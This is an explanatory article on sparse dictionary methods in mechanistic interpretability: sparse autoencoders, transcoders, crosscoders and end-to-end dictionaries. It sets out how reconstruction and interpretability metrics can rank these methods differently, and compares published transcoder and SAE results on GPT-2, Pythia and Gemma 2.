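# Transcoders, crosscoders and sparse autoencoders: how reconstruction and interpretability metrics rank them

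## What are sparse autoencoders, transcoders, crosscoders and end-to-end dictionaries?

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and crosscoders are auxiliary networks that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger neural network, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by the computations inside it. Each method, known here as a sparse dictionary, rewrites a long list of numbers as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. The methods differ in their inputs, the outputs they are trained to produce, and how training measures the error, so their ranking depends on the metric used.

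### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vector. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at a single position. Both parts add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so one running sum passes through the whole network. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. If $x$ is the residual stream just before an MLP, then

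$$y = \mathrm{MLP}(x)$$

is what the MLP adds, and the residual stream afterwards is $x + y$. Intermediate vectors such as $x$ and $y$ are the network's activations.

An MLP consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of $x$ and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It then multiplies a fixed vector by the result and adds it to the output. Explaining an MLP neuron by neuron is difficult because many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

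A likely cause is superposition. On this hypothesis, a network represents more features (properties it computes with, such as "this text is Korean") than it has neurons, because each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and these directions may overlap. For example, a single number can store two features as $h = f_1 - f_2$. If both features are rare, at most one is usually present, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ recovers $f_2$. When both are present, they partly cancel and both readings are too low, an error called interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that, for two features in one dimension, the share of variance a ReLU readout leaves unexplained approaches zero for both features as they become rarer, while every linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance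 unexplained.

A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, though. Shi and colleagues point out that neurons also look polysemantic when the feature directions are perfectly separate but don't line up with the neurons.

### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions from a large set, one can try to learn the set from many examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $a$,

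$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises the squared error $\lVert a - \hat a\rVert^2$. The vector $z$ is usually much longer than $a$: for an MLP with 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained versions with anything from 512 to 131,072 entries. Each entry of $z$ is a latent. Its row in $W_{\text{enc}}$ determines when it is active and how strongly, and its column in $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it writes.

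The function $\sigma$, together with any penalty in the loss, keeps most latents at zero. Without that pressure the exercise would be empty. Two latents per entry, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-a_i)$, copy any activation perfectly and explain nothing. Three sparsity rules are common:

- **L1 penalty:** $\sigma$ is ReLU, and the loss gains a term $\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$ that pushes latents towards zero.
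- **TopK:** $\sigma$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero.
- **JumpReLU:** $\sigma$ passes an entry unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold, one per latent, and otherwise returns zero, while the loss penalises the number of active latents.

The L1 penalty keeps most latents inactive, but it also increases with the size of the active ones, so training shrinks latents that should be large. TopK and JumpReLU largely separate which latents are active from how large they are, as McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper for a public collection of dictionaries trained on Google's Gemma 3 models.

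Many papers call latents "features", but McDougall and colleagues use "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for the property that the model supposedly represents. The distinction is useful because a latent may not match any feature.

### Changing the input and the target

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), transcoders and crosscoders are easiest to learn as one encoder-decoder design with different pairs of input and target, which is how *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) treats them. An SAE's target is its own input vector.

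A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and must predict its output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave the method its first thorough treatment. In the notation above,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

with error $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \hat y\rVert^2$. An SAE on the output of the same MLP has the same decoder equation, but its encoder reads $y$ where the transcoder's reads $x$. The transcoder can therefore take the MLP's place in the network, as a wider layer in which few units are active at once, and this is what makes it attractive for tracing circuits, the chains of features behind a particular behaviour.

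A skip transcoder adds a direct affine path from input to output:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, introduced the skip transcoder to get around a limit on rank. When the set of $k$ active latents is fixed, a plain transcoder is a linear map from $x$ to $\hat y$ of rank at most $k$, so its output can vary in at most $k$ independent directions. In their experiments $k$ is 32, 64 or 128. A ReLU MLP is also linear within any region where the same neurons are active, but its rank there is usually much higher. The matrix $W_{\text{skip}}$ models the part of the MLP that is linear across all inputs, and the latents model the rest. Paulo and colleagues add that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns a skip transcoder into a model of the whole residual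 stream, because the output then approximates $x + y$ instead of $y$.

### Sharing latents across layers or models

Features often stay in the residual stream for many layers, so SAEs trained separately on each layer learn the same feature repeatedly. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical case in which two features are present in five consecutive layers and a third, computed from them, is present in the last three. Ideal per-layer SAEs would need 13 latents for these three features.

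Their remedy, the crosscoder, has one set of latents for a whole set $S$ of activations:

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_{\ell\in S} W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,a^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat a^{\ell} = W^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,z + b^{\ell}_{\text{dec}}.$$

The reconstruction errors at all sites add up in the loss. So do the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors, which weight the sparsity penalty:

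$$\mathcal L = \sum_{\ell\in S}\lVert a^\ell - \hat a^\ell\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i \sum_{\ell\in S}\lVert W^{\ell}_{\text{dec},i}\rVert.$$

A latent that writes to many layers therefore incurs a larger sparsity penalty than one that writes to a single layer with the same strength. Each latent has a separate decoder vector for every layer, so its direction may change from layer to layer. It counts as the same latent throughout because it is active on the same tokens.

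In a basic crosscoder, each latent takes input from every layer, so information from a late layer can help reconstruct an early one. This is harmless for cataloguing features but wrong for causal explanations. In the weakly causal variant, each latent takes input from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones.

The index $\ell$ can also range over models instead of layers, usually a base model and a fine-tuned version of it, given the same text. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a version that encodes each model's activation with a separate matrix, averages the two results, applies the sparsity rule, and reconstructs each activation with a separate decoder. If a latent's decoder vector is long for the fine-tuned model and close to zero for the base model, the latent may represent something that fine-tuning added.

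The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) combines the two ideas: its latents read one layer, like a transcoder's, and write to many, like a crosscoder's. With $x^\ell$ for the residual stream and $y^\ell$ for the MLP output at layer $\ell$, and with biases left out, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define it as

$$z^{\ell} = \sigma(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,z^{\ell'},$$

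and add up the squared errors $\lVert y^\ell - \hat y^\ell\rVert^2$ over all layers. If several MLPs in a row strengthen the same feature, one latent can account for all of them. The price is size, because every pair of an earlier and a later layer needs its own decoder matrix, as does each layer paired with itself. A model with 17 MLPs takes 153 decoder matrices, where a set of per-layer transcoders takes 17.

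### Changing the loss

All the dictionaries described so far are trained to reconstruct the network's activations. Squared error weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, whether or not later layers use it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, consider this the wrong goal. A dictionary can use its latents for ever finer distinctions in the data, and in the limit it could give every data point its own latent.

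An end-to-end dictionary has the architecture of an SAE and a different loss. The reconstruction $\hat a$ takes the place of $a$ inside the network, the remaining layers run on it with their weights frozen, and training compares the resulting next-token probabilities $\hat p$ with the original ones $p$:

$$\mathcal L = \mathrm{KL}(\hat p,\,p) + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1.$$

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero when they agree. This loss does not directly penalize differences between $\hat a$ and $a$. The network might therefore reach the right prediction through computations it doesn't normally use, so Braun and colleagues also test a variant that adds the squared error of the activations at later layers. The loss can be chosen independently of the input and target. For example, McDougall and colleagues first train SAEs and transcoders on squared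 error, then finetune a few of them on a weighted mix of squared error and KL divergence.

| Dictionary | Reads | Must reproduce | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | an activation | the same activation | Which directions make up this activation? |
| Transcoder | an MLP's input | that MLP's output | Which inputs lead to which outputs in this MLP? |
| Skip transcoder | an MLP's input | that MLP's output, with help from an affine path | What does this MLP do beyond an affine map? |
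| Crosscoder across layers | activations at several layers (one per latent in the causal variants) | activations at several layers | Which features persist, and where? |
| Crosscoder across models | two models' activations on the same text | both models' activations | What do the models share, and what has only one of them? |
| Cross-layer transcoder | the residual stream, at one layer per latent | MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones | By what steps did the model reach this output? |
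| End-to-end dictionary | an activation | the model's final output | Which directions matter for the predictions? |

### A toy case: the absolute value

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses a function simple enough to work out by hand. Let $x$ be a single number, drawn evenly from between −1 and 1, and let the MLP have two neurons:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

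An SAE on the output can reproduce $y$ exactly with one latent, $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(y)$, because $y$ is never negative. The inputs 0.7 and −0.7 both give $y = 0.7$, so both give $z = 0.7$. A bigger SAE could not distinguish them either, because its only input is $y$, which does not contain the sign of the original input.

A transcoder needs two latents to compute $|x|$, because $|x|$ falls and then rises, and a single ReLU of $x$ can't do both. The two latents are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, each with decoder weight 1, and they match the MLP's two neurons. The first is active for positive inputs and the second for negative ones, so you can tell from the latents which kind of input produced the result.

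An SAE on the input can have the same two latents. Only its decoder differs from the transcoder's, with weights of 1 and −1 because the target is $x$. The SAE preserves the sign of $x$ but doesn't show that the MLP discards it.

The skip transcoder needs only one latent, active half the time, to compute $|x|$ exactly, because $|x| = -x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. It could equally use $x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Neither solution has the symmetrical layout of the original.

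For the end-to-end dictionary, suppose that the rest of the network responds only to how far $y$ exceeds 0.5. Then $\hat y = 0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(y - 0.5)$ leaves the final output unchanged, with one latent that is active half the time. But it replaces every value below 0.5 with 0.5, which leaves half of the variance of $y$ unexplained.

The ranking of these four dictionaries as accounts of $y$ depends on the metric. The SAE on the output and both transcoders have zero squared error, while the end-to-end dictionary has a very large one. None of the four damages the network's output. The skip transcoder and the end-to-end dictionary average half an active latent, and the other two average one. None of these metrics measures whether a dictionary keeps the sign of $x$, which the SAE loses and which someone asking how the MLP works would want to know.

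### Why one number cannot settle the matter

In real networks, the targets differ in size as well as kind. For example, a residual stream might have a variance of 100, and the MLP output added to it a variance of 4. An SAE that leaves 5% of the residual stream's variance unexplained has an error of 5, which is more than the entire variance of the MLP output. A transcoder that leaves 25% of the MLP output's variance unexplained has an error of 1. The SAE explains a much larger percentage of its target's variance, but it could still capture none of what the MLP added.

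It is fairer to compare a transcoder with an SAE trained on the MLP's output, $y$. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image-generating model, makes this comparison, and the two errors are directly comparable because both reconstructions are in the same space. But the transcoder has the harder task, since it has to predict $y$ from the MLP's input, $x$, while the SAE receives $y$ and has to compress it into a few latents. Equal errors would therefore be some evidence in the transcoder's favour. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) also distinguishes reconstructing a representation from approximating a computation.

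The choice of SAE to compare against also matters when judging how understandable a transcoder's latents are. People and language models try to describe when a latent is active, which depends on the encoder. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore chose an SAE trained on the MLP's input, so that both encoders would read the same vectors. Paulo and colleagues compared against SAEs trained on the output. Either choice is defensible, but a transcoder that beats one kind of SAE may not beat the other.

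The two kinds of dictionary also fail in different ways. For Olah, an SAE describes what an activation contains, so any set of understandable directions that accounts for the activation is legitimate, even if it is a poor basis for following the computation. A transcoder is a stronger claim, that the MLP computes $y$ from $x$ by the transcoder's steps, and this claim can be false even when the transcoder matches $y$ closely on the training data.

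## How are reconstruction and interpretability measured?

How closely a dictionary matches its target is the easiest thing to measure. Write $t$ for the target, which is the activation itself for an SAE and the MLP's output for a transcoder, and $\hat t$ for the reconstruction. The mean squared error is the average of $\lVert t-\hat t\rVert^2$ over many tokens. On its own this number means little, because activations at one layer can be far larger than at another. Researchers therefore divide it by the error of a very crude guess, which is to predict the average activation $\bar t$ every time:

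$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb E\,\lVert t-\hat t\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\,\lVert t-\bar t\rVert^2}.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared error divided by the variance of the target. If the variance is 100 and the squared error is 20, the FVU is 0.20. Many papers instead report variance explained, or $R^2$, which is 1 − FVU, or 80% in this example. An FVU of 0 means the reconstruction is perfect, and an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than always guessing the target's mean.

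A low FVU is easy to reach with enough active latents, so FVU is usually reported with L0, the average number of latents active on a token. For this reason, *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, includes principal component analysis as a baseline. It reconstructs every activation perfectly, but its L0 is about as large as the number of entries in the activation, so it isn't sparse.

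### Damage to the model's predictions

FVU does not measure whether later layers use the parts of an activation that a dictionary reconstructs badly. To measure this, researchers replace the real activation with the reconstruction, as in end-to-end training, and compare the model's cross-entropy loss with and without the replacement. Cross-entropy is the average of $-\ln p$, in nats, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

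If the loss rises from 3.00 to 3.10 nats, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls from 5.0% to 4.5%. Increases of this size are common. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports increases between 0.08 and 0.24 nats for SAEs on nine models, from GPT-2 to Gemma-2-9B. A single direction can cause much of the increase. When the direction of greatest variance bypassed the SAE, the increase fell by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 1% in Pythia-70M.

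Many papers turn the loss increase into a percentage called loss recovered. It needs a third run, in which the activation is missing altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H_{\text{ablated}} - H_{\text{reconstructed}}}{H_{\text{ablated}} - H_{\text{original}}}.$$

If the loss under ablation is 5.00, the example gives (5.00 − 3.10) / (5.00 − 3.00) = 95%. The score depends on the type of ablation. Zero ablation replaces the activation with a vector of zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with its average over many tokens. Mean ablation usually raises the loss less because it preserves whatever is constant about the activation. The difference is especially large in the residual stream, where a vector of zeros is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. If mean ablation raised the loss only to 3.50, the same dictionary would score (3.50 − 3.10) / (3.50 − 3.00) = 80%.

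Measuring recovered loss relative to zero ablation can make an SAE look better than it is. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on the residual stream of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but GPT-4 with this SAE in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure this compute equivalent, but doing so requires a family of models with known training compute, which few researchers have.

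The reference, here the loss with the MLP removed, can also reverse a ranking. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) lists results for SAEs at several MLPs of one model. The SAE at layer 13 raised the loss by 0.0065 nats and recovered 85.5% of the loss. The SAE at layer 20 raised it by 0.0177 nats, almost three times as much, but recovered 87.8%. The layer 20 SAE scores higher only because removing its MLP raises the loss more (0.1455 nats against 0.0452), and the score is calculated relative to that increase.

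Some papers still use zero ablation as the reference, including *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Shaped SAEs* (2026). Percentages from two papers are comparable only if the model, site, text and kind of ablation all match. Reporting the loss increase in nats does not require choosing a reference, but the result still depends on the site.

Cross-entropy is also limited, because it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. Suppose the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model with the reconstruction gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is the correct one, the loss increase at this position is zero, even though the other two probabilities have swapped. The KL divergence between the two distributions is $0.3\ln 4 \approx 0.42$ nats, because it depends on the probabilities of all three tokens.

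The loss can even fall when a reconstruction distorts the model. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024), which presents a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports that this sometimes happened when SAEs trained on a base model were inserted into its chat version and the loss was measured on users' prompts. It attributes this to chat training, which doesn't teach a model to predict what users write, so the model's loss on their prompts can be higher than necessary. Any change in the output distribution raises KL divergence above zero, so it is a better test of whether a reconstruction preserves the model's behavior, although some of the changes it counts may be noise that isn't worth explaining.

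Each of these scores describes a single replacement and its effects. Circuit tracing adds two scores for whole graphs, the replacement score and the completeness score, which measure how much of the traced influence runs through latents rather than reconstruction errors.

### From examples to an explanation score

A dictionary could do well on every score so far with latents that nobody can understand. Reading through thousands of latents by hand takes too long, so researchers usually give the job to language models. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a widely used procedure:

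1. Run the model on a large body of text (they used 10 million tokens) and record where each latent is active and how strongly.
2. Show a language model 40 short passages in which the latent is active, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a short description of the pattern.
3. Give a language model only the description and some new passages, and test how well it can predict where the latent is active.

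The passages used in the second step strongly affect the result. For one latent, the strongest examples led to a narrow description about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of strengths led to a broader description that also covered "buff" and "Buffy", and accuracy in the third step rose from 74% to 93%. But for another latent, the strongest examples led to a clear description about food and leftovers, with 89% accuracy, while the full range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, with 54%.

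There are three common ways to carry out the third step. In detection, the scoring model judges whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. Suppose the test uses 50 passages where the latent is active and 50 where it isn't, as in Paulo and colleagues' comparison of transcoders with SAEs. If the scoring model correctly classifies 35 of the active passages and 45 of the inactive ones, the detection score is (35 + 45) / 100 = 80%. Guessing would give about 50%, and in the tests by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, descriptions assigned at random had a median score of 51%.

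Despite the 80% score, the description could be an unreliable guide to where the latent is active in ordinary text, because most latents are rarely active there. Suppose this latent is active in 1 passage out of 1,000. In 100,000 passages, a scoring model with the same error rates would flag 70 of the 100 active passages but also 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive ones, so less than 1% of its flags would be correct.

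What a score means also depends on the mix of passages. The SAEBench version uses ten random passages and four active ones for each latent. If all ten random passages are inactive, a scoring model that never flags anything is right 71% of the time, so a score of 80% is much weaker than it would be on an even split.

Fuzzing tests individual tokens: the scoring model receives passages with some tokens marked and must decide whether the latent is active on the marked tokens. Simulation is more demanding because the scoring model must predict the latent's strength at every token. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and real strengths. A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, 0 means there is no linear relation, and negative values are possible. Correlation ignores overall scale, so predictions that are all half the real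 values still score 1.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues estimated what each method costs with Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model and 100 passages per latent. They also asked people to rate 81 descriptions and computed the rank correlation between these ratings and each score.

| Score | The scoring model predicts | Cost for 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | which passages activate the latent | $588 | 0.59 |
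| Fuzzing | whether the marked tokens are the active ones | $676 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | the strength at every token | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |

The three scores can differ widely for the same description. A description of verbs that connect a subject with further details, usually in formal or descriptive writing, scored 90% on fuzzing because the marked words were verbs such as "is", but only 43% on detection because nearly any passage contains a verb like that. Another description, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 97% on fuzzing, which only required telling marked links from other marked text, but 0.19 on simulation, which required the harder task of predicting which part of a link activates the latent. It is therefore useful to report more than one score, and an average of detection and fuzzing can hide a poor result on one of them.

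The same metric name can refer to different measures. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports detection and fuzzing as AUC (the probability that a randomly chosen active example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one) rather than as the share of correct answers. It also attributes most of the variance in explanation scores to choices in the pipeline, so a difference of a few points between two papers is weak evidence of a difference between their dictionaries. Within one study, a comparison is sound only if it uses the same text, the same rules for choosing passages, and the same models for describing and scoring for every dictionary.

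A latent with a low score can still be meaningful. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found one with a detection score of only 0.6 that made the model write words related to reputation when they activated it. Its effect on the output was much simpler to describe than the passages that activated it. Conversely, Shi and colleagues note that the network may not use a feature even if it has a good description.

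### Tests with known concepts

Explanation scores start from a latent and look for a concept. Sparse probing instead tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a chosen concept, such as French text or a surgeon's biography. SAEBench averages each latent's activation over a text, picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without the concept, and trains a simple classifier (logistic regression) on those $k$ averages. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts, averaged over 35 yes-or-no tasks. Karvonen and colleagues concentrate on $k = 1$, where a high score means that a single latent can detect a concept accurately.

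The test takes little compute but is coarse. On Gemma-2-2B, all the SAEs clearly beat a classifier that used single entries of the residual stream and had an accuracy of 65%. But their scores were so close that the test barely distinguished architectures, widths or levels of sparsity. Gao and colleagues, who used 61 tasks, also called their version noisy. Both tests cover only the concepts that someone chose to label.

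Sparsity encourages a fault called feature absorption. All pigs are mammals, so a dictionary with one latent for "pig" and one for "mammal" has to activate both for every pig. It can activate just one if the "mammal" latent changes to mean "mammal, except pigs" and the "pig" latent carries both meanings. The result is sparser but harder to understand, because the "mammal" latent now has unexplained gaps. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using first letters, where a latent for "starts with S" might activate on 95% of tokens that start with S and miss an arbitrary 5%.

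The absorption score in SAEBench builds on their test. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's own activations, supplies a direction for each first letter. For tokens where the main latents account for too little of that direction and other latents make up the difference, the score is

$$\frac{\text{contribution of the absorbing latents}}{\text{contribution of the absorbing latents} + \text{contribution of the main latents}}.$$

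If the main latent contributes 1 along the probe's direction and the absorbing latents contribute 3, the token's score is 0.75. Tokens without absorption score 0, and the final figure is the average over all tokens whose first letter the probe identifies correctly. SAEBench's charts show 1 minus this average, so a higher value means less absorption. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) treats absorption as a diagnosis of one fault rather than a measure of general quality, which seems right for a test built on spelling.

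### Fair comparisons: the same target

Reconstruction scores can rank two dictionaries fairly only if both have the same target. An SAE on an MLP's output and a transcoder for that MLP both reconstruct that output, so their FVU can be compared. Their loss increase and loss recovered can also be compared, because both dictionaries replace the same activations in the model, and ablating those activations raises the loss by the same amount. Lieberum et al. and Paulo et al. both compare SAEs and transcoders in this way.

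An SAE on the residual stream and a transcoder reconstruct different activations, and switching to another metric doesn't make their scores comparable. In Gemma Scope, the FVU of SAEs was roughly the same for the residual stream, the MLPs and attention, but the loss increase was consistently higher for the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this is because everything that earlier layers pass to later ones goes through the residual stream, while one MLP usually adds only a small part of it. A large error in the MLP's output is therefore a small error in the residual stream.

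Loss recovered can reverse the comparison. Suppose a residual-stream SAE raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.10, while zero ablation of the residual stream raises it to 13.00. The SAE then recovers 99% of the loss. If a transcoder raises the loss from 3.00 to 3.02, and zero ablation of its MLP raises it to 3.10, the transcoder recovers only 80%, even though its loss increase is one fifth of the SAE's. Neither figure shows which method is better, because the SAE has to reconstruct everything in the residual stream and the transcoder only one MLP's contribution.

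### Fair comparisons: the same sparsity

Even with a shared target, two dictionaries aren't fairly compared if one activates more latents than the other. The three SAEs below, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained at layer 20, show how much this matters. They have the same site and number of latents but differ in the strength of the sparsity penalty.

| L0 | Loss increase (nats) | Loss recovered |
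|---|---|---|
| 24.4 | 0.0177 | 87.8% |
| 46.6 | 0.0141 | 90.3% |
| 91.2 | 0.0116 | 92.0% |

The damage falls by a third as L0 rises from 24 to 91, even though the method is no better. If these rows came from three papers, each with a new architecture, the last architecture would look like the best. Karvonen and colleagues found that fewer active latents often make a dictionary easier to interpret, while more active latents improve reconstruction and reduce absorption. A method can therefore appear to win on either reconstruction or interpretability because of the L0 chosen for it.

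To compare methods across levels of sparsity, researchers train several versions of each and plot the score against L0. The best results form a frontier, where lowering the error requires more active latents. One method is better than another over a range of L0 if its score is better at every L0 in that range. Matching L0 exactly can be difficult because L1 and JumpReLU penalties only influence it, whereas TopK sets it directly. Gao and colleagues therefore interpolated between trained dictionaries to estimate the results at the L0 they wanted.

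A comparison at one matched L0 is fair for that L0, but the ranking may differ at another. In SAEBench, the architectures differed clearly in loss recovered at an L0 below 100, but most were about equal between 100 and 500. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, did best on several other tests at an L0 of 40 to 200 but often lost that lead above 200. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing methods across L0 values from 20 to 200.

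*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features, so two dictionaries with the same L0 could both represent the network's features poorly.

Comparisons also need to match dictionary size, because a dictionary with more latents can reach a lower error with the same number active. Gao and colleagues point out that in the extreme case, a dictionary with one latent for every possible activation has zero error at an L0 of 1 but reveals no structure.

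L0 also doesn't count any computation that bypasses the latents. A skip transcoder with an L0 of 32 uses 32 active latents plus a full affine map applied to every token, while a plain transcoder with the same L0 uses only the latents. Comparing their errors shows which one better replaces the MLP, but not whose latents explain more, because the affine map may account for part of the skip transcoder's reconstruction.

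## Do plain transcoders reconstruct MLP outputs worse than sparse autoencoders?

In 2024, two teams compared plain transcoders with SAEs on the MLP's output in language models. Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did as well as SAEs or better, but Lieberum and colleagues found that they did worse. Two comparisons from 2026 tend to favor transcoders, but one is on an image model and the other is on a small language model with unusual MLPs.

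### Equal or better on GPT-2 and Pythia

Dunefsky and colleagues used GPT2-small (120 million parameters), Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. For each model, they trained several SAEs and several transcoders with different L1 penalties to trace each method's tradeoff between sparsity and loss. Every dictionary had 32 latents per residual stream dimension (24,576 for GPT2-small) and was trained on the same 60 million tokens of web text in the same order. They then measured the model's loss on 3.2 million tokens with each dictionary in place.

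In all three models, the transcoders' frontier was as good as the SAEs' or better, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. But the team tuned the learning rate only on transcoders and, because compute was limited, used the same rate for the SAEs. They tuned the sparsity penalty separately for each method. They acknowledge that better-tuned SAEs might have outperformed the transcoders. The gap could also have seemed to widen because the learning rate suited SAEs less and less as the models grew.

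They also checked whether people could understand the latents. They drew 50 random latents from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, shuffled them, and looked at the passages that most activated each latent without knowing which dictionary it came from. The two dictionaries were well matched, with an L0 of 44 for the transcoder and 48 for the SAE, and model losses of 3.35 and 3.36 nats. The SAE was trained on the MLP's input, so the test didn't cover the output SAEs in the frontier comparison.

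| Judgement | Transcoder | SAE on the MLP's input |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

With 50 latents each, a difference of 41 to 38 could easily be chance. The interpretable latents differed more in what they responded to. Sixteen of the SAE's, but only six of the transcoder's, seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The SAE may have more of these single-token latents because it has to reconstruct everything in the MLP's input, including the token's identity, while the transcoder can ignore whatever the MLP doesn't use.

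### Worse on Gemma 2 2B

Gemma Scope consists mainly of SAEs, but it includes one suite of transcoders, trained on the MLPs of Gemma 2 2B. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on 4 billion tokens, about 67 times as many as in the GPT-2 and Pythia experiments, and used JumpReLU instead of an L1 penalty. At the same L0, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs on the MLP's output did, in layers throughout the model. The paper plots this gap but doesn't report its average size.

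Lieberum and colleagues noted that this reversed the earlier result and listed possible reasons without testing them. One is that transcoders scale less well than SAEs to larger models. This isn't very convincing on its own, because Gemma 2 2B has 2.6 billion parameters, less than twice as many as Pythia-1.4B, and the earlier trend with size went in the opposite direction.

Gemma's gated MLPs are a more specific possible explanation. A neuron in GPT-2 computes one weighted sum of the MLP's input, while a gated neuron computes two, $g$ and $u$. The gated neuron then adds $\sigma(g)\,u$ times a direction $v$ to the MLP's output. When $g$ is large and positive, $\sigma(g)\,u$ is close to the product $gu$. An SAE can represent the neuron's contribution with one latent that measures how far the output extends along $v$. A transcoder latent depends on only one weighted sum of the input. If that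 sum is $g+u$, it equals 8 both when $g=u=4$, where the product is 16, and when $g=2$ and $u=6$, where the product is 12. Several latents together can approximate the product, but this raises L0.

This disadvantage may be small in practice. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) shows that a strongly active gated neuron is selective for roughly one input direction, or two if positive and negative outputs are counted separately. A transcoder can therefore detect the neuron's strongest activations with one or two latents, even if it gets their exact size wrong.

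Gemma 2 also normalizes each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, and the Gemma Scope SAEs reconstruct the normalized vector. A transcoder with the same target has to predict the effect of this normalization as well, while the SAE receives the normalized vector as input. This would also put transcoders at a disadvantage, though Lieberum and colleagues don't list it among their reasons.

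The remaining explanations concern training. JumpReLU may have helped SAEs more than it helped transcoders, for example if shrinkage from L1 penalties had been hurting SAEs more. The earlier study also took no measures against dead latents, which never activate, whereas other researchers reset them during training or choose a design that prevents them. If more latents died in the SAEs than in the transcoders, the SAEs effectively had smaller dictionaries. Lieberum and colleagues also acknowledge that their own transcoder code or the earlier SAE code may contain a mistake.

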